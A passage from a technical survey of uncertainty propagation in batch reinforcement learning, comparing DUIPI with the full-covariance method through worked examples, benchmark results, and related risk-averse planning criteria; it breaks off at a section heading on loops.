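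Keeping the covariances takes less computation than the table suggests. For a fixed policy, the closed form from the previous section needs only one matrix inversion. One can also sample plausible models, as Hans did in his three-state example. A planner can also use the samples to choose a policy, by updating the Q-values in all the models together and using their mean and standard deviation. If updating one sampled model takes about as long as running DUIPI, 1,000 models of the 10 × 10 river would take roughly half a minute. Hans still considers sampling quite computationally demanding and prefers the two propagation methods in practice, but he notes that only sampling approaches the correct distribution of the Q-values as the number of models grows.

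### What DUIPI treats as independent

Hans and Udluft justify dropping the covariances by arguing that they are small in many problems, because different state-action pairs are usually unlikely to reach the same successors. But setting the covariances to zero requires several separate assumptions, and their argument does not cover all of them.

| Quantities that DUIPI treats as independent | Full-covariance method | Effect on DUIPI's σQ |
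|---|---|---|
| Transition estimates of different state-action pairs | usually assumes the same | too low if similar pairs have similar errors |
| Estimated probabilities of one pair's successors | keeps their covariances | too high if reaching any successor is worth a positive amount, or if it is always worth a negative amount; can be too low if the signs differ |
| Values of different successors | keeps their covariances | too low |
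| A successor's value and the estimates used to reach it | keeps their covariances | too low |
| Q-values of different actions, when the policy mixes them | keeps their covariances | too low |

Like DUIPI, the full-covariance method normally makes the first assumption. The assumption fails if, for example, a worn sensor distorts the records in a whole region of the state space, because the errors there are then correlated. The full-covariance method can take these correlations as input, but DUIPI cannot represent them.

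The last three effects always make σQ too low because the discounted numbers of visits, which weight each pair's error in a Q-value, are never negative. If the estimates for one pair are too optimistic, they raise every Q-value from which the policy later reaches that pair, and they lower none. So for a fixed policy and independent errors in different pairs, no two Q-values can have a negative covariance, and leaving out positive covariances can only lower the computed variance.

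The worked examples below are calculations from the update rule and do not come from the papers.

### Probabilities that must sum to one

Suppose an action leads to one of two equally likely successors, each worth exactly 100 in reward plus discounted value. The dataset contains 26 visits. The true standard deviation of the action's estimated value is zero, however wrong the two estimated probabilities are.

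By the frequency formula, each estimated probability has a variance of 0.25/25 = 0.01. DUIPI adds 100² × 0.01 for each successor, which gives a variance of 200 and a standard deviation of about 14. The full-covariance method also includes the covariance of −0.01 between the two estimates, which adds 2 × 100 × 100 × (−0.01) = −200 and brings the variance to zero.

An error of this size can change the planner's decision. With ξ = 1, the lower confidence value of this action is 86, so a planner would choose an action that is certainly worth 87 instead. The spurious standard deviation shrinks as the data grow, but it is still 1.4 after 2,501 visits. It also increases with the number of successors, and would be 19 with ten equally likely successors and 26 visits. Values around 100 are realistic, since a policy that earns an average of 6 per step on the river is worth about 120 at γ = 0.95.

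The size of this error depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Adding 1 to every reward raises all Q-values by 1/(1 − γ) = 20. This doesn't change which policy is best or how uncertain the Q-values are, and the full-covariance method gives the same variances as before. But for the gamble in state 3, a success is now worth 23.805 and a failure 19.705, and DUIPI's standard deviation rises from 0.95 to 7.7. Two engineers with the same data and the same ξ could get different policies from DUIPI just because they measure rewards from different baselines.

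This error can even help by accident. In the previous section's example of a poor state, an untried action seemed to be worth 47.5 and the recorded ones 38. With the recommended prior (α = 0.04), the untried action's standard deviation was only 4.2, so the planner still chose it at ξ = 2. DUIPI gives it a standard deviation of about 21.6, and the planner rejects it even at ξ = 1. But this protection depends on the state values being far from zero. Subtracting 2.5 from every reward spreads the values around zero, which lowers DUIPI's standard deviation to about 4.4, and the planner then chooses the untried action at both ξ = 1 and ξ = 2.

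### Successors that share a future

In the second example, an action leads to one of four equally likely states, each of which always leads to the same fifth state. The fifth state's value is uncertain, with standard deviation σ, and everything else is known. Each of the four intermediate states is worth γ times the fifth state's value, so an error in that value affects them all equally. The original action's value is γ² times that of the fifth state, so its standard deviation is γ²σ.

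DUIPI gives each of the four intermediate states the correct standard deviation, γσ, but then combines them as if their errors were independent. The computed variance is 4 × (γ/4)² × (γσ)² = γ⁴σ²/4, so the standard deviation is γ²σ/2, half the correct value.

The standard deviation shrinks again at every further branching. If each state in a layer leads with equal probability to any of the four states in the next layer, DUIPI halves the standard deviation once per layer, and after five layers its estimate is 1/32 of the correct value. In general, the weights on the successors' variances are γ² times the squared transition probabilities. The squared probabilities sum to 1 only if the transition is deterministic. Some later variance recursions avoid this loss by not squaring the probabilities.

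The argument that different pairs seldom share successors is weak here, because two Q-values can be correlated whenever their actions eventually lead to the same uncertain states, even if they share no immediate successor. At γ = 0.95, the first step accounts for only one of the 20 discounted steps that make up a Q-value. If the policy visits the same part of the state space from almost any starting point, most Q-values depend largely on the same estimates.

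Mixing actions has a similar effect. If a policy chooses between five actions with equal probability, and all five lead to the same uncertain state, the value of the current state is as uncertain as the value of any one action. DUIPI divides the variance by five, so its standard deviation is too small by a factor of 2.2. When ξ is positive, randomising therefore appears to reduce risk through diversification, even when all the actions share the same risk.

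### States that return to themselves

The third example is the state from the previous section that always returns to itself, and its estimated mean reward has standard deviation σr. The correct standard deviation of its value is σr/(1 − γ), or 20σr at γ = 0.95.

DUIPI drops the covariance between the Q-value and the reward estimate, so its update is v := γ²v + σr². The fixed point is v = σr²/(1 − γ²), a standard deviation of 3.2σr. This is too low by a factor of

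√((1 + γ)/(1 − γ)),

which is 6.2 at γ = 0.95 and 14.1 at γ = 0.99.

The factor of 3.2 matches the one for the environment's randomness in the previous section because DUIPI treats the error in the estimated mean as if it were redrawn at every step.

Because of this, DUIPI's standard deviations have a ceiling. At γ = 0.95, they cannot exceed 3.2 times the largest standard deviation that the second and third terms of the update produce in a single round. The true standard deviation can be up to 20 times the error from a single update. The true value can therefore fall below DUIPI's lower confidence value much more often than one would expect from ξ. The section on guarantees examines this problem.

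DUIPI understates uncertainty less when the system takes longer to return to a state. For a loop of k states with known, deterministic transitions and equally uncertain rewards, it understates the standard deviation by a factor of √((1 + γᵏ)/(1 − γᵏ)). At γ = 0.95, that factor is 2.0 for a loop of ten states and 1.08 for a loop of fifty. The error is therefore largest for states in which the system lingers, which is a problem in industrial control, where a good controller often has to hold the plant near one operating point.

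The argument about shared successors does not apply to this example, because its only state-action pair has no other pair to share a successor with.

### Errors in opposite directions

DUIPI's errors can partly offset each other. Under the gambling policy in Hans's example, uncertainty about the odds in state 3 gives the value of state 1 a standard deviation of 6.4 when all covariances are kept. DUIPI, which drops the covariances, gives 1.5. Restoring only the covariance between the estimated probabilities of success and failure would make the result worse, lowering it to 0.5.

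The gambling policy has an estimated value of 6.9 from state 1, while staying put is worth 2. A cautious planner that subtracts ξ standard deviations from the estimated value will prefer staying at ξ = 0.8 if it uses the correct standard deviation. If it uses DUIPI's, it will prefer staying only when ξ is above 3.2.

No single ξ can correct the errors in σQ in these examples, because σQ is too low by different factors for different state-action pairs and too high for some. Choosing a larger ξ would work if σQ were too low by the same factor everywhere.

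DUIPI can still be defended, because the choice between two actions depends on how uncertain the difference between their Q-values is, and an error that raises both equally does not affect the choice. The uncertainty DUIPI loses lies mostly several steps in the future, and two actions available in the same state often share it. The uncertainty it keeps comes mainly from each action's own estimates, and may be a reasonable basis for choosing between them. The method should do badly when one action leads towards a distant, poorly known region and the other does not.

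### RiverSwim and Trap

The most direct published comparison of the two methods comes from two exploration tests in a 2010 chapter by Schneegass and colleagues. A conference paper by Hans and Udluft reports the same results. Unlike in batch reinforcement learning, the learner in these tests interacts with the system, and ξ is negative so that uncertain actions become more attractive. In both tests the learner took 5,000 steps and recomputed its policy after every one, with γ = 0.95 and Dirichlet estimates of the transition probabilities.

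RiverSwim has six states in a row and two actions. Swimming left, with the current, always succeeds. Swimming right from any of the four middle states moves the swimmer forward with probability 0.3, leaves it in place with probability 0.6 and pushes it back with probability 0.1. Swimming left in the leftmost state gives a reward of 5. Swimming right in the rightmost state gives 10,000 with probability 0.3 and otherwise pushes the swimmer back one state. All other rewards are zero, and the swimmer starts in one of the first two states. The best policy is to always swim right, but a learner that has never reached the rightmost state knows only about the reward of 5.

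Trap is a maze with 18 states and four directions of movement. The learner collects a flag, delivers it to a goal for a reward of 1, and returns to the start. One state is a trap with a penalty of 10. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and otherwise sideways.

The comparison included two established exploration methods, R-Max and MBIE-EB. R-Max gives every state-action pair the highest possible value until the learner has tried it a set number of times. MBIE-EB adds a bonus to each Q-value that shrinks with the square root of the visit count. The comparison also included DUIPI-QM, a variant of DUIPI that adds the weighted uncertainty to the Q-values themselves in every round. The table gives each method's total reward over 5,000 steps with the best parameters found, and the uncertainty of the average.

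| Method | RiverSwim (millions) | Trap |
|---|---|---|
| R-Max | 3.02 ± 0.03 | 469 ± 3 |
| MBIE-EB | 3.13 ± 0.03 | 558 ± 3 |
| Full-covariance method | 2.59 ± 0.08 | 521 ± 20 |
| DUIPI | 0.62 ± 0.03 | 554 ± 10 |
| DUIPI-QM | 3.16 ± 0.03 | 565 ± 11 |

The figures for the full-covariance method are averages of 50 trials, and the others are averages of 1,000. One run of RiverSwim, which has only six states, took seven minutes with the full-covariance method and 14 seconds with DUIPI.

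On RiverSwim, DUIPI earned less than a quarter as much as the full-covariance method. Always swimming right would earn about 3.3 million in 5,000 steps, compared with 25,000 for always swimming left. DUIPI's average of 0.62 million is consistent with a learner that finds the large reward in around a fifth of its runs and settles for the small one in the rest. This matches the chapter's description, in which DUIPI gives up and exploits the leftmost state if it hasn't found the large reward after a few tries.

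According to the chapter, DUIPI underestimates the uncertainty in RiverSwim because it drops the covariances. These are large when state-action pairs have a substantial probability of leading to the same successor, as many pairs in RiverSwim do. As a result, DUIPI fails to pass the uncertainty of the rightmost state on to the states further left.

Suppose the learner always swims right and is uncertain only about what happens when it swims right in the last state. The standard deviation of the first state's value is then 37% of the last state's if all covariances are kept, but 0.6% with DUIPI. In the middle states, the squares of the transition probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 add up to 0.46, so more than half of the variance disappears at every step, on top of the discounting. A learner near the start therefore sees almost no reason to explore the far end. The other estimates were also uncertain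 in the actual runs, so these percentages indicate the size of the effect, not the values the learner computed.

DUIPI-QM, which had the highest average on RiverSwim, supports this explanation. It uses the same variances but adds them to the Q-values, so the ordinary Bellman update, which does not square the probabilities, carries the bonus from right to left. However, its Q-values are no longer expected rewards, so one cannot read a policy's value from them. With negative ξ, they can also grow without limit. Hans and Udluft avoid this by requiring ξ + γ < 1. Any negative ξ meets that condition as printed, so they presumably mean |ξ| + γ < 1, which their setting of ξ = −0.049 at γ = 0.95 satisfies. They left open whether the variant would also work for choosing cautious policies.

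The full-covariance method did not perform best in either test. The chapter describes all methods other than DUIPI as performing comparably on RiverSwim, but the full-covariance method earned 18% less than DUIPI-QM, a difference several times larger than the uncertainty of the averages. Hans and Udluft still expect the full-covariance method to be the best in general and attribute the result to "peculiarities of the test domains", but they offer no further evidence for this.

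The Trap result is weaker evidence than it seems. DUIPI's lead of 33 over the full-covariance method is only about one and a half times the uncertainty of that difference. DUIPI did best with ξ = −0.1 on Trap, compared with −2 on RiverSwim, and the full-covariance method did best with −0.05 on Trap. With ξ this close to zero, the uncertainty has little influence on the choice of action, so Trap is a poor test of whether DUIPI calculates that uncertainty correctly.

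### Problem size as an explanation

Scholl and colleagues chose DUIPI over the full-covariance method partly because of these two tests. They note that the covariances made a difference in the problem with 6 states and 2 actions but not in the one with 18 states and 4 actions, and conclude that covariances matter less in larger problems. All of their own benchmarks are larger than these two, so they considered DUIPI sufficient.

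Two problems that differ in many ways cannot establish such a threshold, and the chapter does not claim one. It mentions the strength of the correlations, not the number of states. The calculation for RiverSwim even suggests that adding states makes the approximation worse. Each additional middle state would multiply the gap between DUIPI's standard deviation in the first state and the correct one by about 2.3, so a RiverSwim with 18 states would be much harder for DUIPI than the original.

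A better indicator may be how random the transitions are. In Trap, the squared transition probabilities for a move in open space add up to 0.815, compared with 0.46 in RiverSwim, so far less of the variance is lost at each step. If this indicator is right, DUIPI would have trouble in large problems with many likely successors, but would pass uncertainty on fairly well in small, nearly deterministic ones, except where the system quickly returns to the same state.

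The question still matters in practice because researchers continue to use DUIPI. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) build on the code of Scholl and colleagues and run DUIPI on problems with 26 to about 118,000 states. One of their benchmarks uses randomly generated decision processes in which each action leads to four states with random probabilities. If all combinations of the four probabilities are equally likely, their squares add up to 0.4 on average, which is closer to the sum for RiverSwim than to the sum for Trap.

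Their largest problem is a maze with four actions per state, in which the learner must avoid two moving ghosts. The covariance matrix of its Q-values alone would have about 220 billion entries. Testing how much the dropped covariances matter in such problems would require smaller versions, on which the full-covariance method or sampling can still run.

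## Choosing actions by a lower confidence value

Both methods give the planner an estimated value Q and a standard deviation σQ for each state-action pair. To rank actions, the planner combines them into a single number, the lower confidence value Q − ξσQ, where ξ sets how much the standard deviation counts.

With ξ = 0, the planner ignores σQ and does ordinary planning. A positive ξ favours actions whose values can be estimated from the data with little uncertainty, and a negative ξ favours uncertain actions, as in the exploration tests. Schneegass and colleagues also mention competitions, where a policy with a small chance of an outstanding result can be better than a reliably good one.

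If the error in Q follows a normal distribution, the true value lies above Q − ξσQ with probability 0.84 for ξ = 1 and 0.977 for ξ = 2. The section on guarantees covers how reliable these probabilities are. As ξ increases, the policy approaches the one with the smallest σQ, not a worst-case optimal one as Hans and Udluft write. At ξ = 200, for example, an action worth 10 with a standard deviation of 0.1 ranks below an action worth exactly 0, although no plausible model makes the first action worse.

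### Subtracting after planning

A planner can find a policy as usual, compute σQ for it, and then pick the action with the highest Q − ξσQ in each state. If this changes the policy, Q and σQ are out of date, because they describe taking an action once and following the old policy from then on.

In Hans's three-state example, leaving state 1 and staying there have almost the same average Q-value under the gambling policy, but leaving has the larger standard deviation. At ξ = 1 the lower confidence values are −4.48 for leaving and −4.07 for staying, so the planner switches to staying. But −4.07 is the lower confidence value of staying once and then gambling, not of the new policy, which always stays. If the learner knows that staying always works and gives a reward of 0.1, the new policy is worth exactly 2.

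The stale estimates were too pessimistic here, but they can also be too optimistic. Suppose the old policy leaves a state by a well-understood route, and another action returns to the same state with an uncertain mean reward (standard deviation σr). Taking that action once adds an uncertainty of σr, but a policy that always takes it has an uncertainty of 20σr at γ = 0.95.

### The joint iteration

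Schneegass and colleagues therefore choose the policy inside the planning loop. Each round of their joint iteration has three steps:

1. In every state, find the action with the highest Q − ξσQ according to the current numbers, and make it the policy's action.
2. Do a Bellman update in which the value of each successor state is the Q-value of the policy's action there, even if another action has a higher Q-value.
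3. Update the covariance matrix, or DUIPI's variances, for the same policy.

The penalty affects only which action is chosen and is not subtracted from the Q-values. If the policy converges, Q is that policy's expected discounted reward in the estimated model, and σQ is the standard deviation of Q. The resulting policy is called certain-optimal.

### Why the policy can keep switching

The policy may never converge, for two reasons. The first affects only the full-covariance method. For example, a machine might always return to the same state and have two settings, A and B, with estimated mean rewards of 1.00 and 0.99. The errors in these estimates are independent, and each has a standard deviation of 0.1.

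Always using A is worth 20 with a standard deviation of 2, so its lower confidence value at ξ = 1 is 18.00. Using B once and A ever after is worth 19.99, but A's error counts 19 times instead of 20, which reduces the standard deviation to 1.90 and raises the lower confidence value to 18.09. The planner therefore switches to B. Always using B has a lower confidence value of only 17.80, and using A once before returning to B raises it to 17.91, so the planner switches back to A. The policy repeats the error of whichever setting it uses, so that setting looks riskier than the other.

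Hans and Udluft point out that DUIPI avoids this problem because it leaves out the covariance between Q-values and rewards. In the example, it gives both settings a standard deviation of 0.32, so the policy stays with A.

The second reason, which affects both methods, is that an action can look good when taken once but bad when taken on every visit to a state. Suppose that in some state, action 1 ends the run with a payoff estimated at 10 with a standard deviation of 1. Action 2 pays 0.2 and then, with equal probability, either returns to the same state or ends the run one step later with a different payoff, also estimated at 10 with a standard deviation of 1. The errors in the two payoffs are independent, and ξ is 1.

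If the policy takes action 1, the lower confidence value of action 1 is 9.00. Action 2 then has a value of 9.70 with a standard deviation of 0.67, because it spreads the risk over two payoffs. Its lower confidence value is 9.03, so the planner switches to it. But if the policy always takes action 2, it incurs the delay each time it returns. The value of action 2 drops to 9.43 and its lower confidence value to 8.89 with DUIPI, or 8.52 with all covariances. The lower confidence value of action 1 is still 9.00, so the planner switches back, and the cycle repeats.

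### Mixed policies

In both examples, randomising between the actions does better than always taking either one. In the second, taking each action half the time gives the state a value of 9.80 with a standard deviation of 0.73, and a lower confidence value of 9.08. Schneegass and colleagues compare this to diversification in investing and conclude that certain-optimal policies should in general randomise when ξ is positive, whereas ordinary planning always has a best policy that does not.

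The algorithm starts with equal probabilities for all actions. In round t, it raises the probability of the action with the highest Q − ξσQ by 1/t, up to a maximum of 1, and scales the others down to keep the total at 1. For example, if three actions have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in round 10 and the third has the highest lower confidence value, its probability rises to 0.3 and the other two fall to about 0.44 and 0.26.

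Starting with equal action probabilities has no lasting effect, because the step size in round 1 is 1/1 and the chosen action gets probability 1 in every state. That choice is an arbitrary tie-break, since all Q-values and variances are still zero. Later rounds must correct any wrong choices.

### Whether the iteration converges

Schneegass and colleagues, and later Hans and Udluft, state that the 1/t steps ensure convergence and keep every policy within reach. Every policy is within reach because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so a consistently preferred action reaches probability 1 from any starting point. But the unlimited sum also means that the policy can keep moving for ever, more and more slowly, so the 1/t steps do not ensure convergence.

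Suppose the lower confidence values favoured one action until its probability reached 0.9, then a second action until its probability reached 0.9, and so on. A swing that started in round 100 would end around round 223, and the next around round 495. Every step would be smaller than the last, but the policy would never settle. A stopping rule based on the change per round could end the calculation mid-swing, because by round 1,000 no probability rises by more than 0.001 per round.

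The machine with settings A and B behaves differently. When A's probability is above 0.537, B has the higher lower confidence value, and when it is below 0.537, A does. The policy approaches this balance point because the late steps are small enough for Q and σQ to keep up with the changing policy. The papers do not prove that updates move the policy back toward a balance point in every problem, and they give no example where this fails. Theorem 1 does not cover this iteration.

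The usual convergence argument relies on the fact that, in ordinary planning, switching to a better action in one state never lowers the value of any other state. This does not hold for lower confidence values, so the argument does not apply here. Suppose state X always leads to state Z. The reward in X has an estimated mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 3. In Z, a safe action is worth exactly 9, and a risky one has an estimated value of 10 with a standard deviation of 2. The errors in the estimates of X's reward and the risky action's value are independent.

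At ξ = 1 and γ = 0.95, the safe action has the higher lower confidence value from Z, 9 against 8. From X, the safe action gives 8.55 − 3 = 5.55, while the risky one gives 9.5 − √(3² + 1.9²) = 5.95. The risky action's uncertainty matters less from X because it combines with a larger, independent uncertainty. So no single policy has the highest lower confidence value in both states. A certain-optimal policy must have the highest value at all state-action pairs, so this example has none. The joint iteration takes the safe action because it compares the actions by their lower confidence values in Z.

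### An example with two states

In their 2010 chapter, Schneegass and colleagues test the method on a problem with two states and two actions, using ten recorded transitions. In state 1, action 1 occurs three times with rewards of 1.35, 1 and 1, and action 2 occurs twice with a reward of 1 each time. In state 2, action 1 occurs twice with rewards of 1 and 0, and action 2 occurs three times with rewards of 0, 1 and −1. They assume that all transition probabilities are equally plausible before seeing the data and that the errors of different state-action pairs are independent.

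The table lists the policies that the full-covariance method found. Entropy measures how evenly a policy mixes its actions, from 0 if it never randomises to 1 if it chooses both actions with equal probability in both states. The last column is calculated from the chapter's figures. The method finds the same unmixed policy for ξ = 0, −1 and −2, and that policy's estimated performance changes by 0.341 per unit of ξ, which must be its standard deviation. Extending that line to positive ξ gives the policy's estimated performance there.

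| ξ | Probability of action 1 in state 1 | Probability of action 1 in state 2 | Entropy | Estimated performance (Q − ξσQ) | Same measure for the ξ = 0 policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.421 | 0.421 |
| 2/3 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.458 | 0.202 | 0.194 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.863 | 0.106 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.974 | −0.161 | −0.261 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.987 | −0.409 | −0.602 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.992 | −0.663 | −0.943 |

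As ξ increases, the policy first randomises in state 1 and then in state 2, and at ξ = 4 it chooses each action with probability close to one half in both. The gain from randomising is small for ξ up to 1. At ξ = 4 the gain over the ξ = 0 policy is 0.28, although another deterministic policy might do better than the ξ = 0 policy. The last two rows imply a standard deviation of about 0.25 and an average performance of about 0.35. The cautious policy's expected performance is therefore about a sixth lower than that of ordinary planning, and its standard deviation is about a quarter lower.

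To check these estimates, Schneegass and colleagues sampled decision processes from the prior, ran the policies in each, and weighted the results by how likely each process was to produce the ten observations. The evenly mixed policy performed best at the 10th percentile. They report that the method's policies approximately match the best ones at the corresponding percentiles. However, the test used the correct prior, and the sampled processes satisfied the independence assumption by construction.

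### How much of the gain from mixing is real

Mixing settings reduces model uncertainty if the errors in their estimates are independent. When a policy uses settings A and B equally often, its value depends on the average of two estimates, and independent errors partly cancel in an average. If both estimates are wrong in the same way, for example because of a faulty sensor, averaging does not reduce the error.

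In the machine example, always using A has a lower confidence value of 18.00 at ξ = 1. The half-and-half policy is worth 19.90 on average, and its lower confidence value depends on the correlation between the two reward errors:

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the policy's value | Lower confidence value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 18.49 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 18.17 |
| 0.8 | 1.90 | 18.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 17.90 |

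Mixing actions does harm when the correlation is above 0.8. The full-covariance method accounts for this only if the user supplies the correlation. DUIPI never accounts for it and also ignores the future that two actions share, so it overestimates how much a mixed policy diversifies.

In the 2010 chapter, DUIPI's equations square the policy's probabilities when computing the variance of a state's value, but a misprint in the pseudocode omits the square. The misprinted formula averages the variances of the actions, so mixing equally uncertain actions doesn't reduce the computed uncertainty. A cautious user might prefer this formula because the variance of a weighted average is never larger than the weighted average of the variances, whatever the correlation. However, it overstates the uncertainty when the errors are independent.

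Even the full-covariance method compares actions by their individual standard deviations. Schneegass and colleagues acknowledge that it does not use the covariances between Q-values directly when choosing an action. The covariances affect the choice only through the variances of later rounds.

### The percentile criterion

Erick Delage and Shie Mannor developed a closely related approach at about the same time. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, look for the policy π and the largest number y for which

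Pr(value of π in the true model ≥ y) ≥ 1 − ε.

The probability is over all models that are plausible given the data, and ε is the failure probability the user accepts. The value is an average over a given distribution of starting states. In finance, y is called the value-at-risk.

Schneegass and colleagues also start from a probability statement, but they use a separate lower value for each state-action pair and require each one to hold with a given probability. This does not give the probability that all of them hold together. The percentile criterion applies a single probability statement to a single number. It also depends on the starting states, which resolves the conflict between states X and Z, since the best policy may differ depending on where runs begin.

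The criterion has an efficient exact solution if the transition probabilities are known and the uncertainty about the mean rewards follows a normal distribution. The formula appears in a set of slides by Mannor (2007), *Decision Making and Reinforcement under Learning Parameter Uncertainty*. Let x(s,a) be the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s, μ the estimated mean rewards and Θ their covariance matrix. The solver then maximises

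Σ x(s,a)μ(s,a) − f·√(xᵀΘx),

where f depends on ε and is 2 for ε = 0.023. The constraints require the visits to each state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from other states. This is a lower confidence value with ξ = f, for the value of the whole policy. The problem is convex, so a standard solver finds the best policy without any risk of oscillation, and the policy may be mixed.

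For the machine with two settings, this method uses A 53.5% of the time at f = 1, while the joint iteration settles at 53.7%. The results differ slightly because the joint iteration compares single deviations from the current policy and does not maximise the value of the whole policy. The difference is large in the example with X and Z, where the percentile criterion takes the risky action 91% of the time if runs start in X and never if they start in Z. The joint iteration never takes it from either start.

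Outside this special case, the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in its size. According to *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, this is true even with known transitions if the reward uncertainty can follow any distribution. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) traces the difficulty to the number of possible policies and notes that even maximising the average value over several possible models is NP-hard.

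For uncertain transitions, Delage and Mannor maximise an approximation of the average value over the plausible models, expanded to second order in the errors. They prove that the result is within a term proportional to 1/√(εN) of the best percentile, where N is the smallest visit count. Mannor describes this as practical for about 1,000 states. The objective contains no penalty for uncertainty and relies on having enough data for the average and the percentile to be close. The bound is ten times as wide when N is 1 as when N is 100, so it offers little protection in the border regions that motivated the Siemens work. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) instead approximates the criterion by planning against the worst model in an ambiguity set, which is tractable if the set is defined separately for each state and action.

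Schneegass and colleagues justify their method by pointing out that it accepts any covariance matrix, whereas Delage and Mannor need particular priors. However, Schneegass and colleagues have no proof that the joint iteration finds the policy with the highest lower confidence value, and the example with X and Z shows that it can miss that policy.

### Subtracting a penalty in every update

The joint iteration keeps the variance in a separate recursion. The alternative is to subtract a penalty from the Q-values themselves in each round, as the variant DUIPI-QM does. After each Bellman update, it applies

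Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) − ξσQ(s,a),

and Hans and Udluft use the modified values both to choose the policy and in the next round's update.

A penalty inside the update accumulates linearly, like a reward, whereas the other approach adds up variances and takes the square root at the end. Two cases illustrate the difference. Both have known transitions, γ = 0.95, and an estimated standard deviation of σr for every mean reward. In the first, a single state always returns to itself. In the second, an endless chain leads through states that never repeat and have independent errors.

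The simplest inner penalty subtracts the new uncertainty, σr, from each reward. Count-based methods similarly subtract a multiple of 1/√N(s,a). In both cases, the σr penalties add up to σr(1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 20σr, while DUIPI gives a standard deviation of 3.2σr. With ξ = 1, DUIPI-QM subtracts σQ at each update, and because σQ already includes the uncertainty of later states, the total penalty is 20 × 3.2σr = 64σr.

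| | State that returns to itself | Endless chain of independent states |
|---|---|---|
| Correct standard deviation | 20σr | 3.2σr |
| DUIPI | 3.2σr | 3.2σr |
| Penalty of σr in every update | 20σr | 20σr |
| DUIPI-QM with ξ = 1 | 64σr | 64σr |

The correct way to add uncertainty over steps depends on whether the policy encounters the same uncertain estimate again. When it keeps returning to one state, the same error repeats at every step, so the linear sum is exact. In the chain, each step has a new error, and errors in different directions partly cancel, so the sum of squares is exact. Real problems lie in between, like the loops of ten and fifty states in the previous section.

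DUIPI-QM cannot use ξ = 1 here if the condition that Hans and Udluft set for exploration, |ξ| + γ < 1, also applies to a cautious version. With ξ = 0.049, the size used in the exploration tests, the total penalty is 3.1σr in both cases, almost the same as DUIPI's with ξ = 1. The two methods differ more when σQ varies from state to state, because DUIPI-QM then also penalises a state for the uncertainty of the states that follow it.

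The linear penalty has two advantages that partly make up for its excess caution. First, the standard deviation of a sum is never larger than the sum of the standard deviations, whatever the correlations, so adding correct one-step uncertainties never gives too low a total. Second, if the penalties are fixed in advance, subtracting them from the rewards leaves an ordinary decision problem, so planning converges, one policy is best from every state, and randomising brings no benefit. The planner would take the safe action in Z whether it started in X or Z, and would always use setting A on the machine.

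These advantages weaken if the penalty depends on the Q-values, as it does in DUIPI-QM when transition probabilities are uncertain. Lower Q-values can then increase the computed uncertainty, which lowers the Q-values further, so ξ needs a limit.

Neither approach can distinguish a loop from a chain. Both pass a single number from each state to the one before it, and these numbers start from the same σr and follow the same rule in a loop as in a chain.

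## Later variance recursions and their use with neural networks

Since 2017, several groups have kept DUIPI's basic plan of passing one variance per state-action pair back from the successors but changed how the successors' variances combine. Others have replaced the table of states with neural networks and pass uncertainty through the networks.

### The uncertainty Bellman equation

O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, derived a recursion for an upper bound u on the variance of each Q-value. With a discount factor it reads

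u(s,a) = ν(s,a) + γ² Σ P(s′|s,a)·π(a′|s′)·u(s′,a′),

where the sum runs over all successor states and the actions available there, and P is the average transition probability over all models that are plausible given the data. The local uncertainty ν is the variance that the pair's own estimates contribute:

ν(s,a) = Var(mean reward) + Qmax² · Σ Var(P(s′|s,a)) / P(s′|s,a).

Qmax is the largest absolute value any Q-value can have. With a Dirichlet prior, ν is at most a constant divided by the visit count.

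For a fixed policy, the bound holds under three conditions:

- The system never visits a state twice in the same run.
- The mean rewards lie within a known range.
- The estimates for different state-action pairs are independent. The paper doesn't list this as an assumption, but the proof needs it.

The proof treats the error in Q(s,a) as an average of the successors' errors, weighted by their probabilities. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so the variance of the weighted average is at most the weighted average of the variances. The recursion therefore has P where DUIPI has P², and the bound holds whatever the covariances between successors are.

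The local term is crude, as O'Donoghue and colleagues admit. In the earlier example, an action visited 26 times has two equally likely successors, both worth exactly 100. The correct standard deviation is zero, but DUIPI gives 14 and the formula for ν gives at least 20, because both ignore that the two probabilities must sum to one.

O'Donoghue and colleagues used the variance for exploration, so they made uncertain actions more attractive. They also trained a neural network to predict u while it learned to play 57 Atari games. They call this version a heuristic because the games contain loops and the policy keeps changing. Its median score was 126% of a human expert's, compared with 79% for the same learner with random exploration. None of their tests used a fixed dataset.

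### Weighting by P or by P²

Suppose an action has k equally likely successors, and the value of each has variance v. Leaving out the discount, DUIPI passes on k × (1/k)² × v = v/k. The uncertainty Bellman equation passes on k × (1/k) × v = v, which is k times as much. The correct variance depends on the correlation ρ between the successors' errors:

v · (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k.

DUIPI gives the correct variance if the errors in the successor values are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), and the uncertainty Bellman equation does if they are identical (ρ = 1). For four equally likely successors whose values each have variance v, with ρ = 0.5, the correct variance is 0.625v, while DUIPI gives 0.25v and the uncertainty Bellman equation gives v.

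The same ordering holds for unequal probabilities and variances. The correct variance is DUIPI's sum plus covariance terms, which are never negative when the policy is fixed and the estimates are independent. The weighted average of the variances is the correct variance plus the expected spread of the successors' errors around their average, which is also never negative.

The uncertainty Bellman equation weights actions by π instead of π², so a policy cannot lower its computed uncertainty by mixing equally uncertain actions.

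RiverSwim, the row of six states on which DUIPI failed, shows how much the weights matter. Suppose again that the learner always swims right, with γ = 0.95, and is uncertain only about swimming right in the last state, where one update has an error with standard deviation σ. The correct standard deviation of the first state's value is then 2.05σ. DUIPI gives 0.006σ. Weighting by P gives 0.74σ, which is enough for a learner at the start to detect the uncertainty at the far end. However, this is still below the correct figure, even though the method is supposed to give an upper bound.

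### Loops break the bound

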